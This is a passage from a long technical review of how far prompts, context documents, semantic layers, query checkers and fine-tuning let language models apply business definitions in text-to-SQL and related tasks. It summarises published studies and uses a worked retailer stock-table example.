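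Most of these experiments used a few dozen demonstrations. Models can now read far longer prompts, so people can supply hundreds or thousands of examples. This practice is called many-shot prompting, after Agarwal, Singh and colleagues' *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). Longer prompts can also hold whole reference works, so a user can give a model both the rules and the examples.

Tanzer and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Machine Translation from One Book*. They gave models a grammar of Kalamang, a newly documented language absent from the models' training data, and reported that the models could translate it. The grammar contains both explanations and example sentences with translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, separated the two to find out which the model was using. They tested Google's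 Gemini 1.5 Flash on 100 sentences and scored the overlap of characters and words with a reference translation, out of 100:

| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's translated sentences (about 1,200) | 15,600 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
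| The same sentences with word-by-word notes | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A small selection of the sentences | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| The sentences, a word list and 400 more sentences | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

The translated sentences with notes scored almost as high as the whole book, with less than a quarter of the text. The explanations doubled the score when they were the only material, but added almost nothing once the model had the translated sentences. Even a plain word list scored higher than the explanations. This is partly because correct words raise the score, and a grammar's explanations are not meant to teach vocabulary.

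More examples in the prompt helped in some cases and hurt in others, even when every example was correct. Adding 400 sentences to the book's sentences and the word list raised the score by 6 points for translation into Kalamang and 12 for translation into English. But a selection of about 800 tokens worked much better for translation into Kalamang than all 1,200 sentences at once.

The model could make some use of grammatical information in a different form. Aycock and colleagues wrote prompts from a database of standard language features, such as word order. When the task was to pick the correct sentence over a scrambled version, the model scored up to 8 points higher with these prompts than with the whole book. For a retailer, the translation results are a reason to give the model example queries rather than a long stock manual. They are weaker evidence about a one-sentence rule such as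 "never add `units` across days", because such a rule is much easier to use than a 500-page grammar.

The Kalamang results are also hard to reconcile with the strict view that prompts only point to tasks a model has already learned. The models could already translate, but a prompt that only pointed to that ability could not supply the meanings of Kalamang words.

### Right answers without the right rule

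A model that answers correctly may still not have found the rule behind its examples. Liu, Wan and Liu tested this in *Beyond Prediction* (October 2026). Each item in their prompts had seven or eight attributes, each set to low, medium or high, and a label that depended on only some of them. In business terms, an order might count as urgent when its value is high and the stock is low, regardless of its weight, age and other attributes. Other rules in the study required any one of several conditions, or at least a certain number of them.

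Four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights saw 100 or 200 labelled examples. The researchers checked that the examples left only one possible rule. They then asked the models either to label new items or to state the rule, and applied the stated rule to the same items. Half the items had each label, so guessing would score 0.50:

| Method | Accuracy on new items |
|---|---|
| The model labels the items directly | 0.67 to 0.83 |
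| The rule stated by the model labels the items | 0.50 to 0.63 |

No model ever named exactly the right set of attributes. On average they listed 6.6 to 7.5 attributes as relevant, nearly all of them. The rules they stated mislabelled about a third of the items that the models had labelled correctly. The models did much better when given the true rule, so the main difficulty was finding it.

When a rule required every condition to hold, a hint naming the relevant attributes let the models recover the whole rule in 19 to 84% of cases, depending on the model. Adding the levels that count for each attribute raised this to 97 to 100%. When Liu and colleagues added one wrong level to each attribute's list, recovery fell to 31% for one model and 59% for another. Recovery usually fell further for the other types of rule.

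Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help, but fine-tuning did. After fine-tuning on both tasks, a much smaller model with 7 billion weights recovered 97% of the rules, and the accuracy of its direct predictions rose from 64% to 98%. It also did well on types of rule that were not in its fine-tuning data. All of these models are older, and newer ones may be better at stating rules from examples alone.

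For text-to-SQL, this makes it risky to have a model read a company's past queries and write down the definitions behind them. The definitions could be wrong even if the model's own queries are mostly right, and correcting the definitions might not fix whatever the model used to write its queries.

### What still divides the two views

The evidence now supports a combination of the two views. Recognition works in small models with few examples, while learning needs larger models and benefits from more examples. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning. Both sides can also accept that expectations from training still influence a model after it has read the examples.

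Researchers still disagree about what counts as a new rule. Pan and colleagues concede that a model may connect an unfamiliar label to a concept it already has, in which case what they call "learning" would be an advanced form of recognition. Likewise, a model that can tell two strangers' messages apart probably already knew that people differ in their spelling and choice of words. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) interprets the adaptation to reversed and meaningless labels as Bayesian updating, the same mechanism Xie and colleagues use to explain task recognition. If the list of known tasks includes every combination of familiar operations, choosing from the list is very hard to distinguish from learning a rule.

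Under both views as they now stand, examples could teach a model that the retailer leaves code 7 out of its stock figures only on Fridays. A model that has learned this rule should also apply it to a question that resembles none of the examples, such as one about average stock by month, but a model that relies on similar examples may not. None of these experiments tested this on a database.

The plateau with reversed labels is hard to explain under either view. A model doing gradient descent should eventually follow the examples, and so should one doing Bayesian updating, unless it gives the reversed task zero prior probability. The models Kossen and colleagues tested kept some of their original preference even when no more examples would fit. If the same holds for column names, a column called `x7` should be easier to explain to a model than one called `units` that records something else.

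## The view that the right documents are enough

People who build working systems often care less about whether a prompt selects an ability or teaches a new one. Many of them believe that information is the main thing capable models lack. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, argue that leading models can generally apply a business rule they have read but can't reliably guess one that nobody has written down. On this view, a retailer that wants correct stock figures should explain in the prompt what `units` means.

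Documents are also cheaper to change than a model's weights, easier to inspect and quicker to withdraw, so a company might prefer them even if the model makes a few more errors than it would after training.

### Making a model helpful with a prompt

The first evidence concerned general behaviour. After its initial training, a model only continues text, so it may respond to a question by repeating it or adding more questions. Companies usually correct this by fine-tuning the model on good answers and on people's ratings of its answers. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, tried a prompt instead, on models with 13 million to 52 billion weights. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations, totalling 4,600 words, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. The team put these before the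 user's message, and the model continued in the same manner.

The researchers then wrote roughly 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse reply. With the prompt, the models chose the better reply more often, and accuracy rose faster with model size. None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, but the prompted models also improved on the questions about avoiding harm. On coding tests, the prompt lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the two largest.

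A long prompt takes up room in every exchange, so Askell and colleagues also trained a model to behave without the prompt as the original did with it. They call this context distillation. If C is the prompt and X is any text that could follow, the training minimises a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

difference between P(X | C) in the original model and P(X) in the new one

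Distilling a prompt into a model differs from fine-tuning the model on the prompt itself. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on that list predicts similar lists but doesn't predict that the next text will begin with 64. People comparing the prompted and distilled models preferred the prompted one only about 53% of the time. A company could therefore try out a rule as text in the prompt and train it into the model later.

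Askell and colleagues didn't expect prompts to be enough to make models safe. A model prompted to imitate an honest assistant might still imply that it can book a flight when it can't. The models scored best on the honesty questions, but they "certainly do fabricate information" in open conversation. The example conversations in the prompt could show how an honest assistant talks, but not which facts this particular model could get right or which tasks it could do.

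### How far a few examples go

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, suggested why a short prompt can have such a large effect. They took answers from a fine-tuned model and checked, token by token, what the untuned version would have written. With the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the tuned model's token was the untuned model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three choices 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" or the opening of a refusal, so fine-tuning seemed to have changed the model's style much more than its knowledge.

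They then wrote a prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three model answers, 1,011 tokens in all. OpenAI models rated the replies to 1,000 test instructions on a scale of 1 to 5. With URIAL, the untuned Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for the version its developers had fine-tuned. The 70-billion-weight Llama 2 also did slightly better with URIAL than with fine-tuning (4.74 against 4.67), but the 7-billion-weight version did worse (4.33 against 4.47).

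These results held up only in part when Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used a different test, MT-Bench. Each item in it has a first question and a follow-up, and the maximum score is 10:

| Model | First question: URIAL | First question: fine-tuned | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
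| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Llama 3 and GPT-4, the more capable models, did much better with fine-tuning than with URIAL, especially on follow-ups. One likely reason is that each URIAL example contains a single question and answer. When Zhao and colleagues used examples with two rounds, the follow-up score of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 rose from 5.31 to 6.44, though the fine-tuned version still scored 7.73. Adding examples stopped helping after 10 to 30.

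URIAL's written rules had little effect on the scores, but its examples mattered, and their answers had to match their questions. When all six examples paired an answer with the wrong question, the Llama 3.1 model's first-question score fell from 7.81 to 2.13. Min and colleagues found a much smaller drop with random labels, probably because a mismatched answer damages an example far more than a wrong label does.

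Some of URIAL's apparent success came from having the model always write its most probable next token, as Lin and colleagues did. With that setting, an untuned Mistral model scored 6.61 on first questions without examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

Zhao and colleagues also gave both methods the same examples, in sets of 3 to 4,000. With high-quality examples, prompting and fine-tuning did almost equally well on first questions, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups. Companies now rarely have to choose between them, because the models they buy have already been fine-tuned in this way. Documents have to add information about a particular organisation or task.

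### Policies that a model reads when it is used

Content moderation suits this approach because every website has its own rules and changes them often. A conventional classifier learns one set of rules from labelled examples. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models that instead read a developer's own written policy along with the message to classify (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). A film forum that decides to allow spoilers a week after release would only have to edit a sentence in its policy.

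OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it matched the expected label under every policy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that both models beat gpt-5-thinking, which surprised the researchers because the new models are small. The result supports keeping the rules in text. But OpenAI had fine-tuned the models for safety classification, so the result also suggests that training can make a model better at applying rules it reads. According to TechInformed, the report also notes that classifiers trained on large labelled collections can still do better on some complex risks, and that the new models may be too slow or expensive to run on everything.

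### Instruction files for coding agents

Coding agents are models that can read and edit a project's files and run commands. Developers often give them a file called AGENTS.md, which describes the project and how to work on it. More than 60,000 open-source projects have one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such files help four agents fix bugs and add features. The tests used 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from 12 less familiar ones whose developers had written their own files.

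Files written by the developers raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4% on average, and files written by a model lowered it by 0.5% on the well-known projects and 2% on the others. None of these changes was statistically significant. The model-written files also increased costs by 20 to 23%.

The agents followed the instructions. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which partly explains the extra cost. However, descriptions of how a project was organised didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner. An agent can usually find that information by looking through the project. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using these files for unusual practices and leaving out what the project already documents.

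Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller test with two agents and up to 17 tasks, repeating each task three times. Claude Code succeeded in 24 of 45 runs without a context file and 25 with one. Codex succeeded in 30 of 51 without and 29 with. The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Khatri also examined the failures that came closest to success. In one, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that renewed it only after a request had failed. Khatri blames such failures on a lack of skill, because the project's file contained no fact that would have prevented them.

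A sentence about renewing tokens early might well have fixed that program, but someone would have had to foresee the problem, and a general project guide can't anticipate every task.

The file did change how one agent worked. With a warning in the file that a project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes, Claude Code ran it 2.44 times per task instead of 3.67. Its average time fell by about a quarter, though this comes from only five tasks.

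Documents helped much more in *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *SkillsBench* tested "skills", which are folders of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts, templates or examples. It ran 18 combinations of models and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had prepared. With skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, where models have seen more relevant material in training.

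Adding more text often made results worse. Short and standard-length skills raised the success rate by 19.0 and 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive ones raised it by 0.7. Skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, in some cases because they prescribed a needlessly complex method or replaced a better one the model would have used by default.

It matters a good deal who writes a document. When Li and colleagues tested three combinations with skills that the agents had written for themselves, success was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. The agents sometimes overlooked their own files and sometimes followed instructions that were wrong.

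The 16.6-point average gain probably overstates what a typical company would see, because the researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and gave each task skills that suited it. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes a test that addresses the second problem by having agents choose from whatever skills they have installed. Some skills also contain working code, so part of the gain comes from programs the model could run.

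### Hints for database questions

Database questions are a good test of this view, because the model can often write the query and lacks only a fact about the data. BIRD, the test set introduced earlier, supplies such facts as a short hint with each question. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite its original results for GPT-4 and for people:

| | Without hints | With hints | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
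| GPT-4 | 34.88% | 54.89% | 20.01 |
| People | 72.37% | 92.96% | 20.59 |

The hints helped people as much as they helped GPT-4, which suggests that they contained information neither could work out from the question and schema. But GPT-4 stayed about 38 points behind people, so it evidently had other difficulties that the hints didn't address. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer systems have closed much of this gap.

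BIRD's hints are also unusually convenient because each one was written for a particular question. A model given the hint "center means `pos = C`" doesn't have to select the right definition from the many a company might have. However, Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite audits that found about 7 to 10% of the hints missing or incorrect, so a more careful set might have helped more.

A larger gain comes from *Automating pharmacovigilance evidence generation* (2024), a study of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for side effects. It tested GPT-4 on 60 questions about a company's internal data. Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who attribute the study to Bayer, report that GPT-4 answered 5 questions correctly (8.3%) with only the schema and 47 (78.3%) with a document explaining the business context.

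The same study also showed GPT-4 a smaller part of the schema without the document, and its success rate rose from 8.3% to 50%. Rumiantsau and Fokeev interpret this as confirmation that the document was responsible for the improvement seen when it was included. But GPT-4 made this large gain without any new information, which suggests that much of its difficulty lay in picking the right tables out of a large schema, and that a document can help by narrowing the choice as well as by adding facts.

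### Cube's test with three models

Rumiantsau and Fokeev ran their own test at Cube, a company that sells semantic layers. A semantic layer is a set of definitions linking business terms to a database. It can be a document that the model reads, as in this test, or code that software enforces. Cube sells the second kind, so it has a commercial interest in showing that definitions matter, but it has published its questions, document and results for others to check.

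The database was a Microsoft sample of retail data with 25 tables. Three models each wrote a single query for each of 100 questions, without being able to run drafts or correct mistakes. They did this once with only the schema and once with an additional document of about 2,200 tokens, written by an analyst who knew the data. Another run of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the models under test, compared the results with those of reference queries. One reference query used too much memory to run, which left 99 questions:

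| Model | Schema only | With document | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The document corrected about half of each model's errors and introduced a few new ones. Each model answered only once under each condition, so some of the corrections and new errors may be due to chance. The differences between models were not statistically significant, with or without the document. On these questions, adding the document reduced errors much more than switching between the three models did.

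The errors that went away were mostly ones that the schema could not have prevented:

- **Wrong table.** In this company's usage, "sales" meant online sales unless the question said otherwise. With only the schema, the models often used a table that covered every sales channel.
- **Stock added across days.** The inventory table held daily counts, like the retailer's `stock` table. The models frequently added up about three years of them and got totals roughly 1,000 times too large. The document's rule to use the latest count for each product and store fixed this on essentially every relevant question.
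- **Wrong formula.** The models guessed at measures such as return rate and inventory turnover, and the document gave the formulas.
- **Special codes.** Promotion number 1 meant "no discount", so queries about discounts had to leave it out.
- **Wrong date.** The data ended on 31 December 2009. Asked about "last quarter", the models counted back from the present day and found nothing.

Opus still got 32 answers wrong and the other two models got 31 wrong each, nearly a third of the total. Many of these questions involved percentiles, correlations or rankings with a threshold, which the document didn't define. Others needed long queries in which a small slip changed the result, and a few were ambiguous. Rumiantsau and Fokeev expect a longer document to fix all of these errors. They didn't test this, and a longer document is more likely to supply a missing definition than to prevent a slip in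 a long query. The SkillsBench results also give reason to doubt that adding text will keep helping.

The choice of questions probably made the document look more useful than it would be in everyday use at a company. Many questions deliberately depended on facts like those above, and the analyst hadn't seen the *final* versions of the questions, but earlier drafts could have influenced the document. The test is good evidence that models can use a relevant rule when given one, but weaker evidence about how often a company's document will contain the rule that the next question needs.

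Cube also tested an agent that had to use tools to access equivalent knowledge. The agent did no better than the models that had only the schema, but Cube gave few details of this experiment.

### What a document would say about the stock table

For the retailer's `stock` table, a document of the kind Cube tested might begin like this:

```
Stock
- `stock` has one row per store per day. `units` is the number of
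  units on the shelves at closing time.
- "Units in stock" means the latest count for each store, added up
  over the stores. Never add counts from different days.
- Do not use `deliveries.units` for stock. It counts units received.
- "Today" means the latest day in the table.
```

The second line answers the manager's question, since 80 plus 40 is 120. It is also more precise than the correct query given earlier, which kept only the latest day in the whole table. Suppose store B hadn't yet sent in its count for 3 June. That query would then return 80 and leave out store B entirely. Following the document, a model would use store B's count from 2 June:

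```
SELECT SUM(units) FROM stock AS s
WHERE day = (SELECT MAX(day) FROM stock
             WHERE store = s.store);
```

This returns 130 (80 plus 50), which is probably what the manager wants. But someone at the retailer has to decide that, and writing the document forces them to.

The document still doesn't cover every question about stock. If the manager asks for the average stock over the three days, a model might write `AVG(units)`, which gives 68.3, the average for one store. The average for the whole company is the mean of the daily totals 150, 140 and 120, or 136.7. Adding up all six rows and dividing by three gives the same figure, but the rule against adding counts from different days seems to forbid this. Another line in the document could make the method clear: "For average stock, add up the stores for each day, then average the days."

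Another line of documentation would cover the staff-goods convention from earlier: stock excludes goods with code 7 on Fridays. A reader who knows SQL could apply it at once, and people who hold the document view expect a capable model to do the same.

### OpenAI's data agent

OpenAI has built a much larger system on this principle for its own staff. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, describe an agent that answers questions about the company's 70,000 datasets. It used GPT-5.2 when they described it. Emma Tang, who leads the team that built it, told VentureBeat: "We don't have a fine-tuned model." Everything the agent knows about OpenAI's data therefore comes from its context, which the team divides into six layers. The last column below shows what each could contribute to the question about stock:

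| Layer | What it contains | For the stock table |
|---|---|---|
| Table usage | Column names and types, links between tables, past queries | Earlier stock queries that keep only the latest day |
| Human annotations | Experts' descriptions of tables and columns | "`units` is an end-of-day count" |
| Codex enrichment | Facts that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, extracts from the code that produces each table | The program adds one row per store each night |
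| Institutional knowledge | Messages and documents from Slack, Google Docs and Notion | A message saying that store B was late with its count |
| Memory | Corrections and discoveries saved from earlier conversations | A manager's correction of 410 to 120 |
| Runtime context | Results of live queries and information from other data systems | The latest day in the table is 3 June |

The first three layers are combined every day and stored in searchable form. When someone asks a question, the agent retrieves only the parts that seem relevant, and it can query the database if those parts are missing or out of date. It can also retry when a query returns no rows, which the models in Cube's test could not do.

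The third layer is the least common in other systems. Xu and colleagues argue that the code that builds a table often contains information missing from the table's columns and past queries, such as whether the table leaves out some users. The retailer could use this code to find out whether `units` is a daily count or daily sales, even if nobody had written a description.

The memory layer makes corrections easy to add and withdraw. When a user corrects the agent, it offers to save the correction for that user or for everyone. People can edit what it has saved. In one case, a saved note gave the agent an exact string that it needed to filter for a particular experiment and couldn't have guessed.

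OpenAI has published very little evidence of how much these layers improve the answers. The only comparison is a pair of screenshots of the agent working on one question, about daily users of ChatGPT's image generator, with and without memory. The agent was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds without memory, while the screenshot with memory shows 1 minute and 22 seconds. This comparison measures speed, not accuracy.

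The team measures accuracy internally. It keeps a set of important questions with handwritten reference queries, runs the agent's queries, and has a model grade how they differ from the references. Xu and colleagues describe this procedure but give no scores. Outsiders therefore can't check their statement that the six layers together are "dramatically reducing errors", and nothing the team has published shows which layers matter most. The team told VentureBeat that it estimates the agent saves two to four hours per question, but gave no supporting data for that either.

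The team's less flattering observations are more informative, though the team published no figures for them either. Xu and colleagues found that very detailed instructions made results worse, because questions that looked alike often needed different steps. Tang said the agent also did better in tests with less material, provided the material was accurate and well chosen. This agrees with the SkillsBench result on long documents, and it means a company can't simply put everything it knows into the prompt.

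Tang also described the agent as overconfident. It would choose a table and start the analysis without checking whether another fitted better, so the team added instructions to compare more candidates first. Tang called finding the right table "the biggest problem with this agent," even with all six layers in place.

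## The view that meaning must be enforced by software or trained in

A model can overlook or misapply a definition in its prompt. In Cube's test, nearly a third of the answers were still wrong after the models had read a document written for that database. Some companies and researchers therefore want to put the definitions in software that writes or checks the query, so that the model can't get them wrong. Others want to train the model further, so that good queries depend less on how well it follows instructions.

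### A semantic layer that writes the SQL

With a coded semantic layer, the model doesn't write SQL at all. Someone at the company first defines each measure and lists the columns that people can filter by. A simplified definition for the `stock` table might look like this:

```
measure: units_in_stock
  table: stock
  column: units
  across days: keep the latest count for each store
  across stores: add
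filters: store, day
```

When the manager asks how many units store A has in stock, four things happen:

1. The model reads the names and descriptions of the available measures and picks `units_in_stock`.
2. It sends the layer a short request that names the measure and the filter `store = 'A'`.
3. A compiler, which is an ordinary program with no language model in it, checks that the measure and the filter exist.
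4. The compiler writes the SQL from the definition, and the database runs it.

The compiled query would be:

```
SELECT SUM(units) FROM stock AS s
WHERE day = (SELECT MAX(day) FROM stock
             WHERE store = s.store)
  AND store = 'A';
```

This returns 80, and the same request without the filter returns 120. The wrong answer of 410 can't occur, because the model can't request a sum over days. The definition could also exclude staff goods on Fridays, and the model wouldn't need to be given that rule.

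The compiler has to combine filters and definitions correctly. If the manager asks for the stock on 2 June, a query that picks the latest day and then filters by date finds nothing, because the latest day is 3 June. The compiler has to apply the date first, which gives 90 plus 50, or 140. An engineer solves this once in the compiler, whereas a model that writes its own SQL has to get it right in every query.

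If the manager asks for average stock and nobody has defined that measure, the semantic layer returns an error. A model writing SQL might return 68.3, the average for one store, without warning. In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) consider this the most important difference in practice. They work at dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer.

People and dashboards can use the same layer, so everyone gets the same figure. This matters because a company's systems often label the same customers or products differently and apply different rules to them, as MIT Sloan's *Why a semantic layer is pivotal to your AI strategy* points out.

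The model still has to choose the measure. If the layer also contains `units_delivered` and the model picks that by mistake, the manager gets an accurate count of units delivered instead of the figure they asked for.

### Tests on an insurance database

Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, tested a related approach at data.world, a company that sells it. They used an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things an organisation deals with and how they are related. The model writes its query in terms of these things, such as claims and policies, in the query language SPARQL. Software then translates the query into SQL using a mapping that someone wrote in advance, so the model doesn't have to work out how to join the tables.

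GPT-4 answered 43 questions about 13 tables from a standard insurance data model. It was right 16.7% of the time when it wrote SQL directly and 54.2% when it went through an ontology. On questions that needed more than four tables, it got none right with direct SQL and 36 to 39% right with the ontology.

However, the SQL prompt had only the schema, while the other prompt had the ontology's description of the business. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better documentation, which a person could also have added to the SQL prompt.

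Ganz and Perigaud ran 11 of these questions through newer models in 2026, 20 times each. The percentages below show how often each method was right:

| Questions | Sonnet 4.6, own SQL | Sonnet 4.6, layer | GPT-5.3 Codex, own SQL | GPT-5.3 Codex, layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 that the layer could express | 62.5 | 100 | 51.2 | 100 |
| 3 that it could not | 70.0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| All 11 | 64.5 | 72.7 | 64.5 | 72.7 |
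| All 11, after adding three tables | 90.0 | 98.2 | 84.1 | 100 |

With the original tables, the layer answered all but three questions, which it could not express because they needed longer chains of joins than it allows. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* reports 0% on those three for every year and model.

To close this gap, Ganz and Perigaud had a language model write three new tables that joined existing ones, and the matching definitions. They did this knowing the 11 questions, so the last row shows how well a layer works when someone has prepared it for the questions people will ask.

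The new tables also raised the accuracy of direct SQL by 20 to 26 points, more than the 8 to 16 points by which the layer then led. On this test, organising the data well helped more than stopping the model from writing SQL. Models have also got better at writing SQL on their own. GPT-4 scored only 32.7% on the same questions in 2023.

In a preliminary comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 was right only about 87% of the time on questions the layer could express. Ganz and Perigaud state that the layer never silently returns wrong data, but they don't say whether the failures were error messages or correct figures for the wrong measure.

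Software from a rival company, Bodo, has since answered all 11 questions correctly in all 20 runs. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports that it did so without hand-written definitions. Two systems now have perfect scores, so the test can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

### Checking a query after the model has written it

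The model can also write its own query, which software then checks against rules. Allemang and Sequeda (2024), in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, added such a checker to data.world's system. Suppose the ontology states that `soldByAgent` leads from a policy to an agent, but the model's query uses it to lead from an agent to a policy. The checker compares the types and describes the contradiction in English. GPT-4 is then given only that description and the faulty query, and rewrites the query. After three failed repairs, the system answers "unknown".

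On the insurance questions, 72.55% of the answers were right, 8% were "unknown" and 19.44% were wrong. Allemang and Sequeda report a gain of about 30 points over a baseline of 42.88%, the share of queries that both passed the first check and gave the right answer. But the same prompt had scored 54.2% without a checker in the earlier study. The baseline may be lower because the checker rejected some queries that were already right, so the real gain is probably closer to 18 points.

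A checker like this can only find queries that contradict the ontology. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) gives the example of a query that answers "Who founded Dublin?" with the people *born* in Dublin. The query passes because every type is correct. The 410 query would also pass, since it adds up a column of numbers from the right table.

They tested such checks on UniProt, a public database of proteins, using answers from seven current models. A check based on UniProt's own published ontology flagged 18.9% of the wrong answers and 16.8% of the right ones, so it was barely better than random. They also altered correct queries, for instance by replacing a minimum with a maximum. The check based on the published ontology caught none of the 245 alterations that changed a query's meaning but kept its form.

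Another language model can do better here, because it can compare the query with the question. In the same study, a model acting as a judge caught all 41 changed meanings it was given. Real mistakes are harder to spot. In *NL2SQL-BUGs*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) had experts label 2,018 pairs of questions and queries as right or wrong, and the models they tested matched the experts' labels 75.16% of the time on average.

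Finding an error is useful only if the system then responds well. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorLLM*, trained a small model to detect errors in SQL and had GPT-4o rewrite the queries it flagged. They express the overall gain in accuracy like this:

gain = (wrong queries repaired − right queries spoiled) / all queries

Their results on BIRD's 1,534 development questions imply roughly these numbers:

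| GPT-4o's queries | Number |
|---|---|
| Right at the first attempt | 857 |
| Wrong and flagged | 516 |
| Wrong, flagged and repaired | 278 |
| Right but flagged | 128 |
| Right, flagged and spoiled | 119 |

Accuracy therefore rose by (278 − 119) / 1,534, or 10.4 points, from 55.87% to 66.23%. GPT-4o broke more than nine in ten of the correct queries it was told to fix. If it had been told to fix only incorrect queries, the gain would have been about 18 points.

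False alarms matter more as models improve. If 900 of 1,000 queries were right, a detector with the same error rates would flag about 76 wrong queries and 134 right ones. Hong and colleagues saw a similar effect with a stronger system, OpenSearch-SQL, where their method raised accuracy only from 71.38% to 72.29%. When they instead just prompted GPT-4o to correct that system's queries, accuracy fell to 61.28%.

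### Declining to answer and asking back

A system can decline to answer instead of rewriting a doubtful query. Allemang and Sequeda's system declined in 8% of cases, and 79% of the answers it did give were right.

If an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, declining to answer is better when a wrong answer would do more than five times as much harm as no answer. A wrong figure in a company's accounts could easily do that much harm, but a mistake in a quick look at last week's deliveries probably wouldn't. To apply this rule, a system needs a good estimate of the chance of error, which a detector's flag doesn't provide.

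The system can also ask the user what they meant. If the manager asks for "average stock", it could ask whether they mean the average for one store or for the whole company. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, examined every remaining failure of a very accurate model they had trained. In 69% of them, the model had given a valid reading of an ambiguous question, but the reference query used a different one. Better SQL skills would not have resolved these cases, but a clarifying question could have settled many of them.

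The model must detect an ambiguity before it can ask about it, but a model that asks about everything will soon annoy its users. A written definition is better when the answer is always the same. For example, if "stock" always means the latest count, a definition saves the manager from having to explain that every morning.

### When the definitions are incomplete or wrong

A semantic layer covers only what someone has defined. Ganz and Perigaud recommend using it for important figures and letting the model write SQL for everything else. This makes the system more useful but allows the errors the layer was meant to prevent. If the layer has no measure for average stock and the model writes its own query, the manager may still get 68.3. The system should at least show which method produced each number.

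Definitions also need upkeep, which organisations often neglect. Orzechowski and colleagues examined a private database of nearly a billion facts with its own expert-written ontology. In 94.2% of the facts, at least one name didn't match the ontology, mostly because someone had renamed it. Checks based on that ontology flagged most correct answers. UniProt's ontology lists one property as decimal, although all 139 of its values are whole numbers.

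Software can instead derive a description from the data, which takes little effort to repeat whenever the data change. On UniProt, the check built this way flagged only 3.5% of the correct answers, but it caught just 8.2% of the wrong ones. It also could not determine whether `units` is a daily count or daily sales, because the values in the `stock` table fit both.

A wrong definition is particularly dangerous in a layer because the compiler applies it every time. If the analyst had written "across days: add", every report would give 410, and managers might trust the figure more because all the reports agreed. A model that reads the same mistake in a document might sometimes ignore it, and the differing answers could lead someone to check. But correcting one line in the layer fixes every later report.

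### Training facts into a model

A retailer could also fine-tune a model on many questions about stock, each paired with its correct query, until the model uses only the latest day's stock figures without being told to.

In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) compared how well models use new facts from their context and from fine-tuning. They invented the facts so that the models couldn't already know them, then tested whether the models could draw conclusions from them. Some tests reversed a relation, such as asking what is smaller than X after stating that X is larger than Y. Others required combining two facts.

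Given the same information, the models generally drew such conclusions more flexibly from their context than from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could still produce correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. It also worked better when the training data included conclusions that a model had drawn with the facts in its context.

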